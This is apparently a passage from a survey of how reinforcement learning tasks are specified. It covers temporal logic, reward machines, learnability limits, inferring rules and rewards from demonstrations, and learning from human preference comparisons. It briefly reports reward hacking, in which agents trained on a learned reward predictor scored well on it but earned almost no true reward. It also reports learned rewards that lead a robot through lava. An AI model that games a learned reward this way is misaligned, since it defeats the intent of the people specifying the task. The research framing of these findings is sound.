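| a U b (until) | b becomes true at some point, and a is true at every step before that | ¬wet U delivered: the robot keeps off the wet floor until it has delivered the suitcase |

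Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021), in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, write three standard control problems this way:

- In Cart-Pole, a moving cart has to keep a pole balanced: G up.
- In Mountain Car, a car has to get to its goal: F goal.
- In Pendulum Swing-Up, a pendulum has to swing upright and stay there: F G up.

The order of the operators matters. G F up only requires the pendulum to be upright again and again, so a pendulum that spins forever would satisfy it.

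A trajectory either satisfies a formula or violates it. The agent's task is to find the policy with the highest probability of satisfying it.

### Order, memory and composition without numbers

The tutorial *Specification-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Jothimurugan, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) argues that reward design mixes defining the task with guiding the agent while it learns. A temporal logic formula only defines the task. For a warehouse robot that must reach a location without hitting obstacles, the specifier writes F target ∧ G ¬obstacle and doesn't have to decide how many points to deduct for a collision.

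Formulas can also refer to the past. A robot that must go to a shelf and come back has to track which half of the trip it is on, and a reward that depends only on the current step can't provide that information. No such reward can express "always move in the same direction" either, which in temporal logic is G left ∨ G right ∨ G up ∨ G down.

Formulas are also easy to combine. Joining two with "and" gives a task that requires both, whereas someone who adds two reward functions has to balance the trade-off between them.

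The drawback is that a formula does not rank failures. Under ¬wet U delivered, a robot that takes one wet step and then delivers the suitcase fails as completely as one that never leaves the bedroom. After that step, nothing the robot does can satisfy the formula, so it has no reason to deliver the suitcase or even to get off the wet floor.

### From a formula to a reward machine

Standard learning algorithms maximise rewards, so the formula first has to be turned into rewards. Suppose an office robot must fetch coffee, then go to the office, and never touch the plants on the way. The run ends on delivery, so the formula is

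¬plant U (coffee ∧ (¬plant U office))

A program can translate such a formula into a finite automaton, with a few states and rules for moving between them. Adding rewards turns the automaton into a reward machine, like the one for keeping to one direction on the grid. Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020) use this task to explain the idea in *Reward Machines*, except that their office has decorations instead of plants.

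| Machine state | Where the robot arrives | Next machine state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| No coffee yet | Coffee machine | Has coffee | 0 |
| No coffee yet | Plant | Failed, run ends | 0 |
| No coffee yet | Anywhere else, including the office | No coffee yet | 0 |
| Has coffee | Office | Done, run ends | 1 |
| Has coffee | Plant | Failed, run ends | 0 |
| Has coffee | Anywhere else | Has coffee | 0 |

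At each step, four things happen:

1. The robot moves to a new cell of the grid.
2. A labelling function, which is a program that detects the propositions, reports which of them are now true.
3. The machine changes state and gives the reward in the table.
4. The agent chooses its next action from its cell and the machine state together.

*Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (2026) gives a route that shows why the agent needs both its position and the reward machine's state. The robot starts in cell (4, 6), steps left to the coffee machine, steps back to (4, 6), and then goes down two cells to the office. A fixed rule based on position alone can't produce this route, because it would choose the same move both times the robot is in (4, 6). Including the reward machine's state makes "(4, 6) without coffee" and "(4, 6) with coffee" different states, so a grid of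 100 cells has 200 combined states, not counting those where the run has ended. The reward is Markov over these combined states.

The reward machine can also speed up learning if the agent can see its rules. Suppose the robot enters the office without coffee. An ordinary algorithm learns only that this step earned nothing. The method of Toro Icarte and colleagues also learns from the reward the same step would have earned with coffee, which the table gives as 1. When the robot later finds the coffee machine, it already knows the way to the office. The method still converges to the best policy when used with a simple table-based learning algorithm.

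Another of their methods learns a separate skill for each change of machine state, but it can produce a worse route. For example, the skill "get coffee" leads to the nearest coffee machine, even if a different one would make the whole trip shorter.

### Which formulas come with a learning guarantee

An agent that does not know the transition probabilities has to learn about them by trial, and its trials may be unrepresentative. The usual aim is therefore to guarantee that the learned policy is "probably approximately correct", or PAC. This means that after a certain number of trials, the policy's chance of satisfying the formula is within ε of the best possible, with probability at least 1 − δ. The number of trials can depend on ε, δ and the number of states and actions, but not on the transition probabilities, since they are unknown. Algorithms with such guarantees exist for ordinary discounted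 rewards.

Yang and colleagues proved that an LTL formula allows a PAC guarantee if and only if it is finitary. A formula is finitary if, for some fixed number H, the first H steps of any trajectory determine whether the trajectory satisfies it. "The pole is up now and at the next step" is finitary. "Eventually reach the goal" is not, because a car that has failed for a million steps may still get there, and neither is "the pole always stays up", because the pole may yet fall. None of the three control tasks above is finitary.

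The proof uses two environments that look identical until a rare transition occurs. In both, the agent starts in a waiting state with two actions and has to reach a target. In the first, action 1 leads to the target with probability p, action 2 leads to a dead end with probability p, and otherwise the agent stays where it is. In the second, the two actions are swapped. An agent that always takes the right action is certain to reach the target eventually, and one that always takes the wrong action never does.

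The agent cannot tell which environment it is in until it has left the waiting state. The chance that it leaves within N tries is at most 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ. If p is 0.0001, the agent leaves within 1,000 tries at most 9.5% of the time. Otherwise it can only guess, so it cannot be right more than about 55% of the time in both environments.

More tries help, but nobody can know how many are enough, because any number the designer chooses is too small for some value of p. For 90% confidence, the agent needs about 16,100 tries when p is 0.0001 and ten times as many when p is 0.00001.

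The same problem affects every formula that isn't finitary. With each such formula, the agent can go round some loop any number of times, and leaving it could still change whether the trajectory satisfies the formula. Yang and colleagues also ran several existing algorithms on the two environments, with p between 0.1 and 0.001. The number of samples needed to find a near-optimal policy 90% of the time rose steeply as p fell.

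This worst-case result means that no algorithm can guarantee success in every environment, not that an agent will fail in a typical one.

### Why a deadline or a discount helps

If the agent has to reach the target within 100 steps, differences between actions that are too small to detect become unimportant. When p is 0.0001, the right action succeeds in only about 1% of runs, so an agent that has learned nothing and picks the wrong action is within one percentage point of the best policy. When p is large enough for the choice to matter, the agent will soon see the transition it needs.

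Discounting has the same effect. With a discount factor of 0.9 and a single reward of 1 for reaching the target, reaching it after step 44 is worth less than 0.01. *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2023) proves more generally that a task is learnable if, for any ε, there is some number of steps after which nothing can change a trajectory's score by more than ε. Reward machines with discounting meet this condition, as does Littman and colleagues' version of temporal logic, in which each temporal operator has a constant chance of expiring at every step. The proof guarantees that a finite number of trials is enough, but that number may be very large.

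### What the ways round the theorem cost

A deadline or a discount can change which policy is best. Jothimurugan and colleagues give an example in which a robot chooses between two routes. The risky route leads straight to the target half the time and otherwise to a dead end. The slow route leads to a waiting area, from which the robot reaches the target with a small probability ε at each step. For the formula "eventually reach the target", the slow route is best because it is certain to succeed.

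Suppose instead that the robot earns 1 for each step in the target, and later rewards are discounted by a factor γ per step. The slow route is then better only if ε is greater than (1 − γ)/γ, which is about 11% when γ is 0.9 and about 1% when γ is 0.99. Whatever the discount factor, the robot will gamble if the waiting area is slow enough. Some methods use a setting that gives the formula its original meaning in the limit, but how close to the limit the setting must be depends on the unknown transition probabilities.

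Deadlines can have the same effect. If ε is 1%, the slow route reaches the target within 50 steps only 39% of the time, so the robot should gamble if the deadline is 50 steps. The slow route succeeds within 100 steps 63% of the time, so the robot should wait if the deadline is 100 steps.

For many tasks, such as delivering coffee, the specifier wants the target reached within a limited time anyway, so adding a deadline loses nothing. A number of steps is also easier to choose than a discount factor. Jothimurugan and colleagues also consider formulas with a fixed horizon sufficient for many practical purposes. Such a formula converts exactly into a reward of 1 at the deadline if the trajectory satisfied it and 0 otherwise. In plain LTL, bounded formulas are long ("a holds for 100 steps" takes 100 terms), but researchers have designed languages that shorten them. Deadlines are a bigger problem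 for safety rules. "Never enter the lava" becomes "don't enter it in the first 10,000 steps", and the agent has no reason to stay out after that.

Another option is to use knowledge about the environment. If the designer knows that every possible transition has a probability of at least 1%, 161 tries are enough for 90% confidence in the two-environment example. A game's designer can find this minimum probability in the code. For a robot in a real building, somebody would have to know the probability of the rarest event that matters.

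An algorithm can also stop when its time runs out and report how far its policy might be from the best. The reported error can be as large as 1, in which case it guarantees nothing.

### Learning long tasks

Learning can be slow even with a guarantee, because an agent that explores at random may never receive a reward that comes only at the end of a long task.

*A Composable Specification Language for Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (Jothimurugan, Alur and Bastani, 2019) deals with this by giving partial credit automatically. In its language, Spectrl, a user can write "achieve (reach q; reach p) ensuring (avoid O and fuel > 0)". A compiler turns this into an automaton that also stores four numbers: how near the robot came to q, how near it came to p, how close it came to the obstacle O, and its lowest fuel level. A robot that completes the task receives the smallest of the four as its reward,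 and the compiler adds partial credit for robots that get only part of the way. Policies trained with Spectrl completed each task in the paper's benchmark at least 97% of the time.

The user still has to supply a numerical measure for each proposition. Taking the smallest number also means comparing distance with fuel, so the user may have to choose scales instead of weights, because the units can influence which of two successful trajectories the agent prefers.

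The tutorial describes a later method, DIRL, for tasks where an easy first step leads to a dead end. For example, a warehouse robot has to pass through either of two corners and then reach region B, but only one corner connects to B. If both corners earn the same reward, the robot may learn to go to the wrong one and get stuck. DIRL represents the task as a graph, learns a separate policy for each leg, and chooses the path whose legs have the highest product of success rates. A path whose two legs succeed 80% and 90% of the time has a value of 72%, so DIRL chooses it over a path with a value of 0, where the robot reaches the other corner 95% of the time but never gets from there to B.

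DIRL learns the legs in order, because how the robot arrives at a corner determines where the next leg starts. The method no longer guarantees the best overall policy, but in simulated pick-and-place tasks with a robot arm, it outperformed earlier methods with fewer than 400,000 samples.

### Every proposition needs a detector

The formula for the coffee task is precise only if something can reliably detect when the robot has coffee and when it has touched a plant. If a detector mistakes a green chair for a plant, the same formula specifies a different task. The choice of propositions also limits which tasks a formula can express. *Limits of specifiability for sensor-based robotic planning tasks* (2025) derives conditions under which propositions tied to a robot's sensors are sufficient to express a given task.

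One way to reduce the work is to put more of the detector into the formula. *Do It for HER* replaces simple propositions with arithmetic and other conditions. For example, a warehouse robot has picked up the right box if

(x − x₀)² + (y − y₀)² < r² ∧ id = "H123" ∧ weight < 10

where (x, y) is the robot's position and (x₀, y₀) the box's. A general-purpose solver checks the condition at each step, so nobody has to program a detector for it, and a new task needs only a new formula. The full language is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can settle every question about its formulas. The paper therefore removes the operator that compares a variable's value now with its value at the next step.

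The paper tested this on a simulated car in a car park. Rewards were rare, so the agent also learned from unsuccessful runs by treating the state the car had ended in as though it had been the goal. Only the combination of this technique with Toro Icarte and colleagues' method for learning from imagined machine states solved the hardest of the four parking tasks.

However, the solver needs the values of x, y and the weight. A simulator can supply them, but a robot with a camera has to estimate them from images, which again requires a detector.

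*Ground-Compose-Reinforce* (Li, Klassen and colleagues, 2025) instead trains the detectors on recorded trajectories labeled with the propositions true at each step. The agent can then use the detectors to reward itself on any reward machine built from the same propositions. In a simulation with drawers and three boxes, it learned to pick up all three in turn, although no recorded trajectory involved more than one box. On a task that rewarded holding the red box up for as long as possible, it scored 1,538 on average, compared with 736 in the best recording. It was less reliable when it had to reveal and lift a green box that might be in a closed drawer, averaging 0.61 out of 1.

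Li and colleagues also trained a model to predict rewards for whole tasks, without separate detectors. In the drawer simulation, agents trained on its predictions earned high predicted rewards but almost no true reward. Learning each proposition separately therefore reduced reward hacking, but Li and colleagues warn that a proposition can still be ambiguous. A handwritten program supplied their labels, so the results do not show how well the method works with labels from people.

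### Learning from a verdict on the whole trajectory

In the worst case, an automaton's size grows doubly exponentially with the number of propositions, and no finite automaton can count without an upper limit. Brozovich, Zhang and Ying (2026) avoid building an automaton in *Actor-Predictor Architecture for Reinforcement Learning with Formal Specification Objectives*. Their agent learns from feedback on whole trajectories, such as whether a trajectory satisfied the specification or how many times it did so.

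A neural network called the predictor takes as input everything the robot has done so far and estimates the chance that the robot will satisfy the specification. To do this well, it has to track which parts of the task remain, as the state of a reward machine does. A second network chooses actions using the predictor's internal features and the robot's current state. In tests on two tasks for a simulated four-legged robot, a simple classifier recovered the automaton's state from the predictor's features more than 99% of the time.

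In one task, the robot had to keep visiting a blue and a purple landmark, go to a yellow one after any visit to an orange one, and never enter a red one or collide with a second robot. The new method earned an average reward of 0.0905, compared with 0.0724 and 0.0566 for two methods with access to the automaton, though those two methods' results varied widely across training runs. The new method learned most slowly, since it had neither the automaton nor any reward for partial progress.

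In a second test, which required counting, the agent had to do one errand several times and then another the same number of times. More repetitions earned a higher reward. Four of five training runs reached nine repetitions of each errand, but the fifth never got beyond one. An automaton-based method needed 137 states to count up to 15 and reached only two repetitions.

Brozovich and colleagues prove that the predictor's features can replace the automaton if different stages of the task have different chances of success. This condition can fail. Suppose a robot has to bring both coffee and mail to the office. If it is equally far from both, having only the coffee and having only the mail may give the same chance of success. The predictor could then treat the two situations as one, although the robot has to go to a different place in each.

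The method also still needs detectors, because something has to judge each finished trajectory. A person could judge them without writing a formula, but training on the four-legged robot took 1,000 rounds of 512 trajectories each. Methods that infer a formula from a few demonstrations, covered in the next case, require much less work from the specifier.

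## A robot crossing a grid: the task inferred from demonstrated trajectories

A person who cannot write a formula may still be able to show a robot what to do. *Learning Task Specifications from Demonstrations* (Vazquez-Chanlatte, Jha and colleagues, 2017) studies a robot that moves north, south, east or west on a grid of coloured tiles. Red tiles are lava, yellow tiles recharge the battery, blue tiles are water and brown tiles dry the robot. The robot already has instructions to reach a yellow tile and never touch a red one. It hasn't been told that, after stepping in water, it must dry off on a brown tile before recharging. A person conveys this rule through five demonstrations.

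### Three ways to read five demonstrations

The robot can copy the demonstrated moves, infer a reward function that explains them, or infer a rule that separates acceptable trajectories from unacceptable ones. These differences matter most when the grid changes, for example when somebody removes the nearest recharge tile.

| Reading | What the robot keeps | After the recharge tile is gone |
|---|---|---|
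| Copy the actions | A move for each situation in the demonstrations | It walks to the empty tile and has no move for what comes next |
| Infer a reward function | A number for each kind of tile | It plans a new route, but may accept some lava for a shorter one |
| Infer a rule | A test that each trajectory passes or fails | It plans a new route that passes the test, if one exists |

Copying can be enough if the robot will only face situations it has seen. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, list reasons to infer a reward function instead: the agent may have to outperform the person, work in new surroundings or be easy to interpret. A reward function is also usually much shorter than a policy. In this grid, copying the move made on each tile can fail even if nothing changes, because the right move may depend on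 whether the robot is wet.

### From behaviour to a reward function

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function that would explain an agent's behaviour. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced the problem formally in 2000. According to Armstrong and Mindermann, the first methods looked for the reward function under which the demonstrated policy beats other policies by the widest margin. A method from 2006 allowed for imperfect demonstrators. In 2008, Brian Ziebart and colleagues proposed the maximum-entropy model, which has mostly replaced the earlier approach.

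The maximum-entropy model starts from averages in the demonstrations, such as the number of steps on each colour. Many probability distributions over trajectories have the same averages, and the model uses the one that commits to as little else as possible. In a world without chance events, this makes a trajectory's probability grow exponentially with its return:

P(trajectory) = exp(return) / Z

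Z is the sum of exp(return) over all possible trajectories, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. The learning algorithm adjusts the rewards until the model's averages match those in the demonstrations.

In the suitcase task with a penalty of 2, the kitchen route had a return of 6.56 and the wet corridor 6.3. If these were the only two routes, the model would predict that a demonstrator takes the kitchen route 56% of the time. If every reward were ten times larger, the prediction would be 93%. Scaling the rewards leaves the best policy unchanged, but in this model it changes how consistently the demonstrator follows that policy.

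When chance plays a part, a trajectory's probability also depends on luck. Many methods therefore apply the exponential rule to single choices:

P(action a in state s) is proportional to exp(β × Q(s, a))

Q(s, a) is the expected return if the demonstrator takes action a in state s and then acts optimally. The demonstrator acts at random when β is 0 and almost always picks the best action when β is large. Researchers call such a demonstrator noisily rational, or Boltzmann-rational.

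This formula allows for a mistake now but none later, while a variant called maximum causal entropy also allows for later mistakes. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate the difference with two train journeys. One is direct, and the other is slightly faster unless the traveller misses a connection. An optimal traveller might choose the route with connections, but somebody who expects to make mistakes may prefer the direct train.

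### A learned reward that sends the robot into lava

Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues show how a reward function learned with the maximum-entropy method can fail. They removed the water and drying tiles from the grid and learned rewards for lava, recharge tiles and being wet. With a discount factor of 0.69, an agent that maximised the learned reward avoided lava and recharged. They then removed the top-left recharge tile, and the best route under the same reward function crossed lava.

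At this discount factor, five extra steps reduce the value of recharging by 84%, so a short route through lava can score higher than a long safe one. The researchers acknowledge that other discount factors would prevent this, but someone would have to notice the problem and find a suitable one, which defeats the purpose of learning the task automatically.

### Many reward functions fit the same behaviour

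If the robot assumes that the demonstrator acts optimally, the all-zero reward function mentioned earlier fits every demonstration. The noisy models don't have this problem. They predict aimless wandering when every trajectory has a return of 0, so five successful trips in a row would be unlikely under that reward function.

Potential-based shaping changes neither the best policy nor the probabilities in the noisy models, so a demonstration can't show whether the demonstrator's reward function includes shaping bonuses.

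A similar ambiguity arises when the reward depends on the outcome of an action. Suppose a step towards a recharge tile succeeds half the time and otherwise leaves the robot where it is. Two points for arriving and one point for each attempt give the same average reward. If a wall later blocks the tile, the robot earns nothing under the first reward function but still earns a point per attempt under the second.

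Skalse and Abate (2022) prove in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that two reward functions rank all policies in the same order exactly when they differ only in these two ways and in scale. Their later paper, *Partial Identifiability*, concludes that the ambiguity is harmless as long as the agent stays in the environment where it learned the reward function. In a new environment, none of the standard models can guarantee that the learned reward function still favours the right behaviour. This is a serious limitation, because one reason for learning a reward function was that the agent could then work in new environments.

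### Separating what people want from how badly they plan

Armstrong and Mindermann describe a more basic ambiguity. They treat behaviour as the product of a reward function and a planner, which is whatever turns the reward function into actions, including all of a person's biases. Any reward function fits any behaviour if the planner is strange enough. A person who walks around lava might:

- dislike lava and plan well;
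- love lava and always choose the worst available action;
- want nothing at all and move this way regardless.

These explanations predict the same moves however many grids the person crosses, so more demonstrations don't help.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that choosing the simplest explanation, as scientists often do, does not settle such cases. Explaining the behaviour by indifference requires little more than a description of the behaviour. Reversing both the reward function and the planner adds almost nothing to the length of an explanation, so the lava lover is about as simple as the lava hater. A realistic account of somebody's wishes and biases is more complex than the explanation by indifference. The argument depends on measuring simplicity in a "reasonable" programming language, which has no settled definition. Even so, the agent needs some assumption about people that it can't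 get from watching them.

Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues had to make such an assumption because their approximate formula for how well a rule explains the demonstrations gave the same value to a rule and its exact opposite. They assumed that the demonstrator satisfies the intended rule at least as often as random moves would. This is a safe assumption about somebody who has agreed to demonstrate a task. A safe assumption is harder to find for an agent that infers a person's wider preferences from daily life, where people forget things, put off work and misjudge risks in systematic ways.

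### When the model of the demonstrator is wrong

No simple model describes people exactly, so it matters how robust each model is to error. Skalse and Abate (2022) prove that the model of an optimal demonstrator is not robust to any error. The noisily rational model still leads to the correct optimal policies if the real demonstrator takes the best action more often than any other in every state, whatever the pattern of mistakes. A wrong value of β does no harm, because it only changes the scale of the inferred rewards.

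Errors about the discount factor are much more dangerous. For example, shaping a sensible reward function with a potential of −1,000 on lava tiles and 0 elsewhere subtracts 900 points for stepping onto lava, at a discount factor of 0.9. Stepping off one move later adds 1,000 points, which discounting reduces to 900. The two changes cancel, so an algorithm that assumes 0.9 can't distinguish this reward function from the sensible one. If the correct discount factor is 0.91, the 1,000 points are discounted to 910, and each such visit to lava gives the robot 10 extra points.

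Because the potential can be as large as one likes, an arbitrarily small error in the discount factor can lead to a reward function that is nearly unrelated to the true one, as Skalse and Abate (2024) prove in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*. The same holds for small errors in the transition probabilities. Researchers rarely know a person's discount factor precisely, and published estimates vary widely.

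These are worst cases. An algorithm biased toward small rewards, or toward rewards for a few simple features, would probably not select the version with the enormous potential. Skalse and Abate agree that restricting the candidate reward functions could avoid some of the problems, but the restriction must not exclude the true one.

### Inferring a rule from one demonstration

The third reading avoids numerical rewards. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues look for a rule that each trajectory either satisfies or violates. Let s be the share of demonstrations that satisfy the intended rule, and r the share of random trajectories that satisfy it. Applied to trajectories, the maximum-entropy principle gives

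P(demonstration | rule) = P(demonstration by random moves) × s/r

if the demonstration satisfies the rule. If it violates the rule, the last factor is (1 − s)/(1 − r).

Of two candidate tasks, the loose one is to recharge and avoid lava, and the strict one also requires the robot to dry off before recharging if it has been in water. Suppose both tasks are equally likely at the outset, the demonstrator succeeds 90% of the time, and random moves satisfy the loose task 10% of the time and the strict one 4%. The demonstrator steps in water, visits a drying tile and recharges, which satisfies both tasks.

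| Task | Factor s/r | Probability after the demonstration |
|---|---|---|
| Loose | 0.9 / 0.10 = 9 | 9 / 31.5 = 29% |
| Strict | 0.9 / 0.04 = 22.5 | 22.5 / 31.5 = 71% |

The strict task becomes more probable because random moves are less likely to satisfy it. After five such demonstrations, its probability is 99%. If the person had instead recharged while wet, the factor for the strict task would have been 0.1/0.96, or about 0.1, and the loose task would have had a probability of 99%.

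The formula depends only on whether a trajectory satisfies each rule. A dry trip straight to the recharge tile would therefore also raise the strict task to 71%, although most people would learn much more from the detour to the drying tile. The formula also favours the strictest rule that fits. The strictest possible rule is "follow one of these five trajectories exactly", and with that rule the robot would again just copy the demonstrations. The researchers prevent this by deciding in advance which rules to consider.

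### Searching through 930 rules

The experiment used 930 candidates generated from the four colours and a small set of logical and temporal operators. Some were odd, such as a rule that the robot should be wet before it enters lava.

Calculating r was slow, taking 0.4 seconds per rule on average. The algorithm therefore works from strict rules to loose ones and calculates r only when a rule fits more demonstrations than the stricter rules just before it. It calculated r 172 times and took about 95 seconds. It found exactly the intended rule: if the robot has ever been in water and is now on a recharge tile, it must have visited a drying tile since it was last in water.

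The robot can join this rule to the ones it already had with "and". Removing a recharge tile doesn't change what the combined rule means, and a trajectory through lava violates it however long the safe route is. This is a clear advantage over the learned reward function, but the evidence comes from one small grid and a list of candidates known to contain the right answer.

Vazquez-Chanlatte, Shah and colleagues (2021), in *Demonstration Informed Specification Search*, do without the list. Their method searches among all finite automata that read the tile colours, and it repeats four steps:

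1. Propose a small automaton that agrees with the labelled trajectories collected so far. At the start there are none.
2. Work out how a noisily rational agent with this task would act, and find where the demonstration departs from it in a surprising way.
3. Generate a trajectory that branches off there, and reverse its label from success to failure or the other way round.
4. Add it to the collection and start again, favouring automata that are small and make the demonstrations less surprising.

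In the test, a robot moves on an 8-by-8 grid where wind sometimes pushes it downward. In one demonstration, the robot slips into water, goes to a drying tile and then heads for a recharge tile. If the task were only to recharge and avoid lava, the robot could have gone straight to the recharge tile. The method therefore provisionally labels the direct route a failure and searches for a small automaton that rejects it.

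When the robot already knew that it should recharge and avoid lava, the search found a probable automaton from one unfinished demonstration in fewer than six rounds. The whole run took 353 seconds, compared with 820 for a method that tried automata in order of size. With two complete demonstrations and no prior knowledge, the times were closer, at 542 and 617 seconds. Both learned automata included the drying rule but differed from the intended one in other ways, largely because some differences had no visible effect on this grid. The researchers also point out that no demonstration on a grid without lava can teach the robot to avoid it.

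### Newer methods for imperfect demonstrations

A specifier can close that gap by writing down the dangers and leaving the rest to be learned from demonstrations. *Learning specifications for reactive synthesis with safety constraints* (Watanabe, Renninger and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an underwater robot that should visit a shipwreck and a school of fish, in either order, without touching coral. The method learns an automaton from earlier missions and enforces the written safety rules throughout, so the automaton never accepts an unsafe trajectory. It also assigns probabilities to the automaton's transitions to capture how operators preferred to do the task. The robot can then balance these preferences against its own costs, even while the fish move around.

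Recordings can also contain errors. Fahim, Lagoa and Meira-Góes (2026), in *Learning Linear Temporal Specifications from Demonstrations with Uncertainty*, consider every trajectory that could have produced a recording with a limited number of wrong readings. A recording of two yes-or-no facts over two steps contains four readings, so if at most one is wrong, there are five possible trajectories. The method looks for a short formula that fits at least one possible trajectory for each recording. In tests with unreliable recordings, its formulas were closer to the true ones than those of an earlier method that treated the recordings as correct.

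Other methods try to learn rules without a list of templates, or to learn precise distances:

- Cho, Jang and Park (2025), in *ILCL*, use a genetic algorithm that proposes temporal constraints, while a learning agent tries to earn as much reward as it can under them. The method beat earlier ones on four tasks, and the researchers transferred it to a real robot that puts a peg into a shallow hole.
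- *Differentiable SpaTiaL* (2026) starts from 30 demonstrations of moving an object past three boxes. It keeps spatial relations, such as "above" or "right of", that hold in every demonstration, then finds the largest safety margins that all 30 respect.

Such margins can easily be stricter than necessary. If all 30 people happened to stay 20 centimetres away from a box, the learned rule would require 20 centimetres even if five were enough. The demonstrations don't show whether people would have accepted a shorter distance.

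### Performing a task or judging it

A trajectory covers only one situation, so the specifier has to think of other situations and set them up for further demonstrations. The specifier must also be able to perform the task, and few people can steer a four-legged robot over a course they could easily describe.

Two recent methods reduce what people have to demonstrate. *Video2STL* (2026) turns videos into temporal rules and uses them to train robots with different bodies, in tests on four-legged walking and four manipulation tasks. *Composing Learned Robot Behaviors with Temporal Logic at Runtime* (2026) needs demonstrations only of single behaviours, which the specifier later combines with a formula. This saves a lot of work, because ten behaviours can form 10,000 sequences of four. But the specifier has to write formulas, which the demonstrations were meant to avoid.

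The person can also judge trajectories instead of performing them. *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (Roy and Huang, 2026) describes a method in which the computer keeps a list of all formulas that fit the person's answers so far. It picks two, finds a trajectory that one allows and the other forbids, and shows it to the person, who says whether it is acceptable. Suppose a delivery robot should deliver each object before it picks up the next. The computer shows a trajectory in which the robot picks up two objects before making a delivery. The person rejects it, which eliminates every formula that allows it.

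With simulated users, the method identified all 36 target formulas when it compared every competing formula. Starting with ten examples and as many as 5.1 million candidates, it needed an average of 6.2 further answers when any sequence of events was possible and 2.5 in simulated environments. Correct hints in plain language, such as "something required is missing", reduced the number of questions by up to 16%.

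The simulated users never made a mistake, and the computer was given the length of the right formula to within one symbol, so real users would probably have to answer more questions. The figure for the environments is lower because the computer asks only about trajectories that are possible in that environment and treats two formulas as the same if they differ only on impossible ones. If the robot later moves to another environment, those trajectories may become possible, and the robot may be following the wrong formula.

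## Teaching a backflip: a reward inferred from comparisons of behaviour

Almost anyone can say which of two attempts at a backflip looks better, but few people could steer a simulated robot through one or write a reward function for it. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) used such judgements to teach Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, to flip backwards, land upright and repeat. The researchers themselves chose the better clip in each of about 900 pairs, which took them less than an hour, while the robot practised for about 70 simulated hours.

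The team also spent two hours writing a reward by hand, according to OpenAI's blog post on the same work, *Learning from human preferences* (2017). Their formula multiplied the robot's backward roll by a factor that grew with its height, joint movement and backward slide. The robot trained on this formula did flip, but much less elegantly than the one trained from comparisons.

### Show two clips, record the choice, train, ask again

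The method runs in a loop:

1. The agent acts in the simulator, at first at random, and the program cuts its behaviour into clips of one to two seconds.
2. A person watches two clips and picks the better one. They can also call the clips equal or say that they cannot compare them, in which case the program discards the pair.
3. The program adjusts a reward model, a neural network that gives a number for each step, until its numbers predict the person's choices as well as possible.
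4. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm trains the agent to earn as much of this predicted reward as it can.
5. The agent now behaves differently, so the program cuts new clips and asks again.

The steps run in parallel, so the agent doesn't wait for the person's answers. To choose which clips the person compares, the program trains several copies of the reward model and picks the pairs on which the copies disagree most. This was meant to reduce the number of comparisons needed, but in some tasks it worked worse than picking pairs at random.

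People need to keep comparing behaviour throughout training. When the researchers collected all the comparisons at the start, the reward model learned only part of the task. In the table-tennis game Pong, some agents learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, which led to endless, repetitive rallies.

### From summed rewards to a predicted choice

Step 3 needs a rule that connects rewards to choices. Christiano and colleagues add up the predicted rewards in each clip and apply the noisily rational model from the previous case:

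P(clip 1 chosen) = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂))

R₁ and R₂ are the two sums. If they are 3 and 2, the formula gives 20.1 / (20.1 + 7.4), or a 73% chance that the person chooses the first clip. Only the difference between the sums matters, so 103 and 102 give the same prediction. The researchers also assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, which lowers the 73% to 71% and keeps every prediction below 95%.

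Suppose the person chooses the second clip. The model gave this choice a probability of only 29%, so training lowers the rewards for the steps in the first clip and raises those in the second. A robot clip contains between 15 and 60 steps, and a single choice doesn't show which steps led to it. The reward model has to learn that from many comparisons.

### Results on robots and games

| Task | Comparisons by people | Result |
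|---|---|---|
| Hopper: backflips | 900 | Flips and lands upright consistently |
| Half-Cheetah (a two-legged robot): move forward on one leg | 800 | Learned in under an hour of human time |
| Enduro (a racing game): keep level with other cars | About 1,300 | Stays almost exactly level for much of the time, but changes of background confuse it |
| Eight standard robot tasks | 700 each | Nearly as good as training on the true reward |
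| Seven Atari games | 5,500 each | Substantial learning in most, but never past the first level of Q*bert |

In the standard tasks and games, contractors gave most of the feedback, taking three to five seconds per question and 30 minutes to five hours per task. They saw less than 1% of what the agent did. Each result with human feedback comes from a single training run, so small differences between tasks mean little.

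Agents trained on human feedback sometimes did better than agents trained on the true reward. In the usual version of Enduro, an agent that explores at random rarely overtakes another car, so it rarely scores. The contractors rewarded any progress towards overtaking, which gave the agent something to learn from.

The contractors, however, followed written instructions rather than their own idea of the task. For Hopper's ordinary task of moving forward, they were to prefer the clip in which the robot's centre moved further right, and to break ties by the centre's height. The criteria had therefore already been put into words, and the comparisons turned them into a numerical reward. The backflip is better evidence that comparisons can convey a task nobody has put into words, although the researchers did the judging themselves.

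### Two clips that earn nothing

A person who compares clips doesn't have to set weights, write formulas or perform the task, but they lose direct control over how the program uses their choices. They can't adjust how much "land upright" counts, because the reward model is a neural network with no separate weight for it. They also don't choose the formula that turns their answers into rewards.

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, argue that the usual formula, which compares the clips' summed rewards, mispredicts people's choices. In the suitcase robot example, delivery earns 10 points, the wet floor carries a penalty of 2, and the discount factor is 0.9. Two clips start in the kitchen. In one, the robot carries the suitcase through the dining room to the hall, one move from the study. In the other, it carries the suitcase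 back to the bedroom. Both clips have a total reward of zero, so the summed-reward model predicts that people choose each half the time. Most people would choose the first, because the robot is heading for the study.

In another pair of clips, one car is speeding towards a brick wall when its clip ends, while a second car avoids a crash but gets scraped. The second car loses points for the scrape and the first loses none, so the summed-reward model ranks the car that is about to crash higher.

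Knox and colleagues propose that people judge how good the decisions in a clip were. They measure this by regret, the amount of return that the agent gave up by not acting optimally. When actions have certain outcomes,

regret = value of the first state − (rewards in the clip + value of the last state)

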